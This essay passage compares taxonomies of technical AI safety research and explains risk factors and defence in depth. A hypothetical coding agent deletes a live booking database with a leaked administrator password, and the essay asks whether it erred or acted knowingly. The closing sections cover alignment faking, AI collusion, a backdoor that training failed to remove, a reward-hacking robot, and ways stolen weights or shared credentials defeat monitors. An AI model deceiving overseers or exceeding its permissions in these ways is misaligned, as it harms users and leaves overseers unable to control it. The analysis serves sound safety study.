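The word "other" in the list places the three subfields beside alignment, so anyone who quotes them alone leaves out the fourth. Amodei and colleagues' cleaning robot, which earns its reward by switching off its own vision, is an example of an alignment problem. Nobody has attacked the robot, and it may be in a familiar office. Its owner could monitor it or lock its camera on, but it would still have the wrong objective. The word "include" also leaves room for subfields that the sentence doesn't mention.

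### Other ways to divide the work

Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini, who wrote the DeepMind post, claimed only that their three areas "cover a sufficiently wide spectrum to provide a useful categorisation", according to the announcement *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog*. Specification means working out what a system should do, robustness means keeping it doing that under strain, and assurance means watching and controlling it in use. Most of alignment falls under specification, while monitoring and capability control fall under assurance. CSET used the same three areas for a series of introductory briefs.

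For *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, CSET analysts used a different division because they had a different purpose. They looked for groups of related papers on robustness, interpretability (understanding how a model reaches its outputs) and reward learning (teaching a model what people want from examples or feedback). They described AI safety as "a fuzzy catch-all" without clear boundaries. CSET could reasonably use both divisions, since a reader new to the subject and an analyst counting papers need different things.

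Hendrycks and colleagues organised their agenda around hazards. Robustness research helps systems withstand hazards, monitoring identifies them, and alignment steers the system itself. Their fourth area, systemic safety, covers the setting in which people use AI. It includes using machine learning to patch insecure software and to help leaders forecast events, because a well-behaved model can still do damage if an intruder takes control of it or a panicking official misdirects it.

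In 2025 Google DeepMind grouped AI risks, rather than areas of research, into four kinds. Misuse is harm that a user intends. Misalignment is harm from a system that knowingly acts against its developer's intentions, while a mistake is harm that the system causes without realising it. Structural risks arise from the interaction of many people and systems, with no single one at fault. This division fits the broad definition of AI safety well because it separates deliberate harm from several inadvertent kinds. It is less useful for dividing the technical work, since restricting what an agent may do can prevent both misuse and mistakes.

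The first edition of the *Singapore Consensus* (2025) follows a system through its life. Its three areas are assessing risk, developing the system, and controlling it after release. The boundaries depend on what counts as "the system". An external filter that blocks questions about biological weapons belongs to development if engineers count the filter as part of the system, and to control if they count only the language model. (The caption that gives this example has each area's number one too low, apparently by mistake.)

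In that edition, research on helping society adapt to AI was the last part of the area on control. The 2026 edition made societal resilience a fourth area, because the growing number of incidents had shown that prevention alone was not enough. It also moved monitoring of the wider AI ecosystem to this new area, including work on tracing harmful models already in circulation.

Researchers also draw the boundaries of alignment differently. According to *AI Safety in Generative AI Large Language Models* (2024), a 2023 survey of alignment by Ji and colleagues puts robustness, interpretability, control and ethics inside alignment, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues treat robustness and monitoring as separate from it. If one company reports its spending on "alignment" in Ji's sense and another in Hendrycks's, the first may look more committed simply because it counts its robustness team.

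### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

Hendrycks and colleagues also explain how their areas reduce risk. They treat risk as a product of three factors:

$$\text{risk} = \text{prevalence of the hazard} \times \text{exposure to it} \times \text{harm it does}.$$

Their example is a wet floor. Suppose a hospital corridor is wet for 100 hours a year, 20 people an hour cross it while it is wet, and one crossing in 1,000 ends in a bad fall. That makes two bad falls a year. A fan that dries the floor in half the time would prevent one of them, as would a warning sign that sent half the people another way or shoes that halved the chance of falling.

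In the paper's version of the wet-floor example, the fan stands for systemic safety and the sign for monitoring, because people who know about a hazard can avoid it. Robustness corresponds to being less vulnerable, like young adults, who are less likely than the elderly to be badly hurt. Hendrycks and colleagues say alignment makes a system inherently less hazardous. The example has no counterpart for this, but a floor that isn't slippery when wet would serve as one. In a talk, *Surveying Safety Research Directions*, Hendrycks says alignment makes a model "inherently less bad" in case other techniques for controlling it fail.

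The comparison is a little awkward for AI because the person who slips in the corridor is also the person who gets hurt, whereas when the triage tool misreads an unusual heart tracing, the error harms a patient. The tracing is a hazard to the tool, which is in turn a hazard to the patient who depends on it. Anyone who uses the formula therefore has to say which hazard they mean and who or what it threatens.

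It also works better for accidents than for attacks, since a person who wants someone to fall will lead them to the wet patch.

Hendrycks and colleagues place capability control, the removal of dangerous abilities, under monitoring instead of making it a separate area. They reason that developers must remove or prevent a dangerous ability once they have found it. This placement is odd because finding an ability and removing it take different techniques, and developers may also filter training data before there is a model to monitor.

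Capability control affects different factors in the formula depending on the method. Filtering out papers on dangerous biology reduces the hazard because the model knows less. Letting an email assistant write drafts but not send them leaves its errors as common as before but exposes fewer patients to them. Checking users' identities also reduces exposure, by keeping most would-be attackers away from the model. Capability control does not fit neatly into the grouping used by Hendrycks and colleagues because it groups methods by what they restrict, whereas theirs groups methods by the part of the risk they reduce.

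### One deleted database

Suppose a company takes bookings for 300 dental practices. A programmer asks a coding agent to make a slow test run faster. The agent finds the live customer database, which is named "bookings_old", and mistakes it for leftovers from an earlier test. It deletes the database using an administrator's password that somebody had left in a settings file. The automatic alert goes to an employee on holiday. The latest backup is three weeks old, so the practices lose 40,000 appointments.

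People who investigated the deletion with different divisions in mind would notice different things.

| Division | How an investigator might sort the incident | What the investigator would be likely to notice |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness, monitoring and capability control, beside alignment | Misleading name; unread alert; administrator's password; deletion that nobody wanted | Several separate repairs, most of them cheap |
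| DeepMind, 2018 | Specification and assurance, with some robustness | Nobody had told the agent what it must leave alone |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | All four areas | The insecure settings file, which an outside attacker could also have used |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Probably a mistake | Whether the agent knew what it was deleting |
| *Singapore Consensus*, with the area added in 2026 | Failures at every stage | Nobody had tried the agent on a copy first, and the surgeries had no fallback |
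| Ji and colleagues | Alignment, mostly robustness and control | How closely the agent's faults are connected |

Google DeepMind's division depends on what the agent believed about the database, which is hard to establish. The agent made a mistake if it believed the database was unused, but it was misaligned if it worked out that the database was live and deleted it anyway to speed up the test. BlueDot Impact's *What is AI alignment?* warns that it is often very difficult to tell whether a model couldn't do a task or was trying to do something else. Even the agent's written reasoning might not show which explanation is true.

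The answer would change what the developer should do. An agent that misreads names needs better information or more practice with badly labelled databases, while an agent that knowingly destroys data needs different training. If a stranger had planted a note to convince the agent that the database was safe to delete, the deletion would be a case of misuse, and the developer would have to make the agent more resistant to planted instructions.

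The booking company doesn't need to wait for that answer. If it gives the agent a read-only account on the live database, neither a mistaken agent nor a misaligned one can use that account to delete anything. The ordinary list is the most useful of these divisions for the company because each heading suggests a repair the company can make itself.

None of those headings would lead the company to think about the backup, though, or lead the surgeries to print the next day's appointments each evening. A printed list wouldn't make the agent safer, but patients could still turn up and be treated.

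### What remains outside

Two catalogues include much technical work that the list of three subfields doesn't name. *Expert Survey* (2025) lists robustness as one research area alongside others such as theoretical foundations and provable safety, training methods for alignment, scalable oversight (supervising systems that are hard for people to check), and safety in systems other than language models. *Technical AI Safety Research Taxonomy Attempt 2025* (2025) has separate entries for benchmarking, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its flaws), safety cases, and agent foundations (the theory of how an intelligent agent should make decisions).

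Some of this work fits under the existing headings if they are read somewhat broadly. Benchmarking and red-teaming can count as monitoring before release. Hendrycks and colleagues propose that large research groups scan their models for unexpected abilities, and they classify this work as monitoring. The drawback is that "monitoring" then covers tasks as different as designing a biology exam for a model and deciding whom to call when an alarm sounds.

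Formal verification, which uses mathematics to prove that a system meets a stated requirement, can partly count as robustness. The program that sounds an alarm when a weighted sum of 1,000 heart readings is above zero gives a simple example. If an attacker can change each reading by at most 0.04, and each has a weight of 0.01 or −0.01, the most he can take off the patient's score of 0.5 is

$$1{,}000 \times 0.01 \times 0.04 = 0.4.$$

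The score stays at 0.1 or above, so the alarm sounds whatever he does, and the proof shows this without anyone trying an attack. Proofs of this kind are much harder for a large neural network. They also cover only the stated requirement, so a proof about small changes to the readings does not cover a nurse attaching the wires to the wrong patient.

Other work doesn't fit any of the three subfields, even if they are defined broadly. Research on how an agent should reason about a world that includes the agent might eventually help with alignment or robustness, but it is too early to know which. A safety case uses evidence from every subfield, so it doesn't belong to any one of them. The subfields also leave out the security of the computers that hold a model's weights.

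The largest omission from the three subfields is societal resilience. Technical examples include tools that help defenders repair software faster and systems that screen orders for synthetic DNA, so that someone with a model's instructions for making a virus still can't buy the materials. This work can protect people even from models whose developers took no part in safety efforts, which makes it especially valuable against the misuse of open-weight models.

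Resilience mostly helps with harms from which people can recover, so it does little to address the existential risks that concern Bostrom. Much resilience work also belongs to other professions. A hospital needs spare pumps whether a burst pipe or an AI-assisted attack disables the first ones, and counting all such preparation as AI safety would make the field hard to distinguish from good management. It seems sensible to count resilience work as technical AI safety when AI changes what the defender has to do, for example when models find software flaws faster than people can repair them.

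With alignment included, the usual list covers most of what engineers can do to a particular AI system. It covers less well the evidence that the system is safe and the world around the system.

### Safeguards that fail together

A division can also wrongly suggest that each subfield is a separate line of defence. Safety engineers call the use of several such lines "defence in depth". They often picture each safeguard as a slice of Swiss cheese whose holes are the conditions where it fails. An accident gets through only where the holes in every slice line up.

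If three safeguards each fail 1 time in 10, and their failures are independent, all three fail together with a probability of

$$\frac{1}{10} \times \frac{1}{10} \times \frac{1}{10} = \frac{1}{1{,}000}.$$

Now suppose that a single cause defeats all three 1 time in 20. Each safeguard still fails 1 time in 10 overall, so it must also fail sometimes when the shared cause is absent. If $r$ is the chance of that, then

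$$0.05 + 0.95\,r = 0.1 \quad\Rightarrow\quad r \approx 0.053.$$

The chance that all three fail together is

$$0.05 + 0.95\,r^3 \approx 0.0501,$$

or about 1 in 20. That is 50 times the figure for independent failures, though each safeguard is exactly as reliable as before.

A fourth safeguard of the same kind would hardly help, because the shared cause would defeat it too. The developer would do better to replace one of the three with a safeguard that fails twice as often, 1 time in 5, but for unrelated reasons. The chance that all three fail together would then drop to about 1 in 95.

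A developer who tests each safeguard separately can't tell whether the failures share a cause, since each safeguard fails 10% of the time either way. In 100 tests of the safeguards together, the developer should expect five joint failures if there is a shared cause, and would probably see none if the failures were independent. But this works only if the tests include the shared cause.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, asked how far alignment techniques share their weaknesses. They compared seven techniques with seven conditions that might defeat them:

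- Developers are unwilling or unable to bear the cost of safety.
- AI abilities become extreme or improve in sudden jumps.
- Models learn early in training to pretend to be aligned.
- AI systems collude with one another.
- Narrow training, such as training on insecure code, makes a model misbehave much more widely.
- Judging an answer is not much easier than producing it.
- Good behaviour in training fails to carry over safely to new situations.

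| Technique | How it works | Conditions that might defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback | People rate the model's answers | 5 |
| Reinforcement learning from AI feedback | Another model rates the answers by written rules | 6 |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | A weaker supervisor trains a more capable model | 6 |
| Debate | Two models argue and a person picks the winner | 5, and 1 unclear |
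| Representation engineering | Developers find and alter activations linked to concepts such as honesty | 2 |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks into easier ones for weaker models, then trains a model on the combined results | 2 |
| Scientist AI | A model explains and predicts but doesn't pursue goals | 1, and 2 unclear |

The first three techniques are the easiest to add to companies' existing training methods, but they are also the most alike. All five conditions that threaten human feedback also threaten the other two, so using all three would give a company much less protection than three independent techniques would. Scientist AI and iterated amplification share fewer weaknesses with them, but Dung and Mai expect companies to be reluctant to use either because it would reduce performance too much or require too much human labour. They think combining debate with representation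 engineering is more promising in the near future. These two techniques differ in most of their weaknesses, though both depend on good behaviour carrying over to new situations.

These counts are judgements, which Dung and Mai call exploratory, and some are debatable. They mention deception and collusion as possible problems when discussing iterated amplification, yet mark it as free of both in their table. But they cite one experiment from 2024 that supports the general worry. Researchers gave language models a backdoor that made them misbehave only when a particular trigger appeared in the prompt. Human feedback, training on examples of good behaviour and adversarial training could all fail to remove the backdoor, even in combination.

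Dung and Mai deliberately leave out monitoring, safety evaluations and methods for handling distribution shift. They suspect that these would add useful protection because they differ so much from the techniques in the table. This is plausible, since some safeguards don't depend on the agent's goals. For example, a read-only database account prevents an agent from changing the data whether its training failed through deception, collusion or bad luck.

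Even so, one event can defeat several very different safeguards. A thief who copies a model's weights escapes the developer's monitors, filters and user checks, and can then retrain the model to undo its alignment. If a company builds its monitor from the same model as its agent, both may miss the same danger. A company short of money may cut the staff who review alarms and relax the agent's permissions in the same month.

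An engineer can therefore tell little from the subfields' names about whether two safeguards are independent, and has to ask what would make each one fail. The booking company might respond to the deletion by keeping a log of the agent's actions, limiting the agent's normal account and making a backup every night. But if the administrator's password is still in the settings file, and it opens the log and the backups as well as the database, an agent that uses it can get past all three safeguards.
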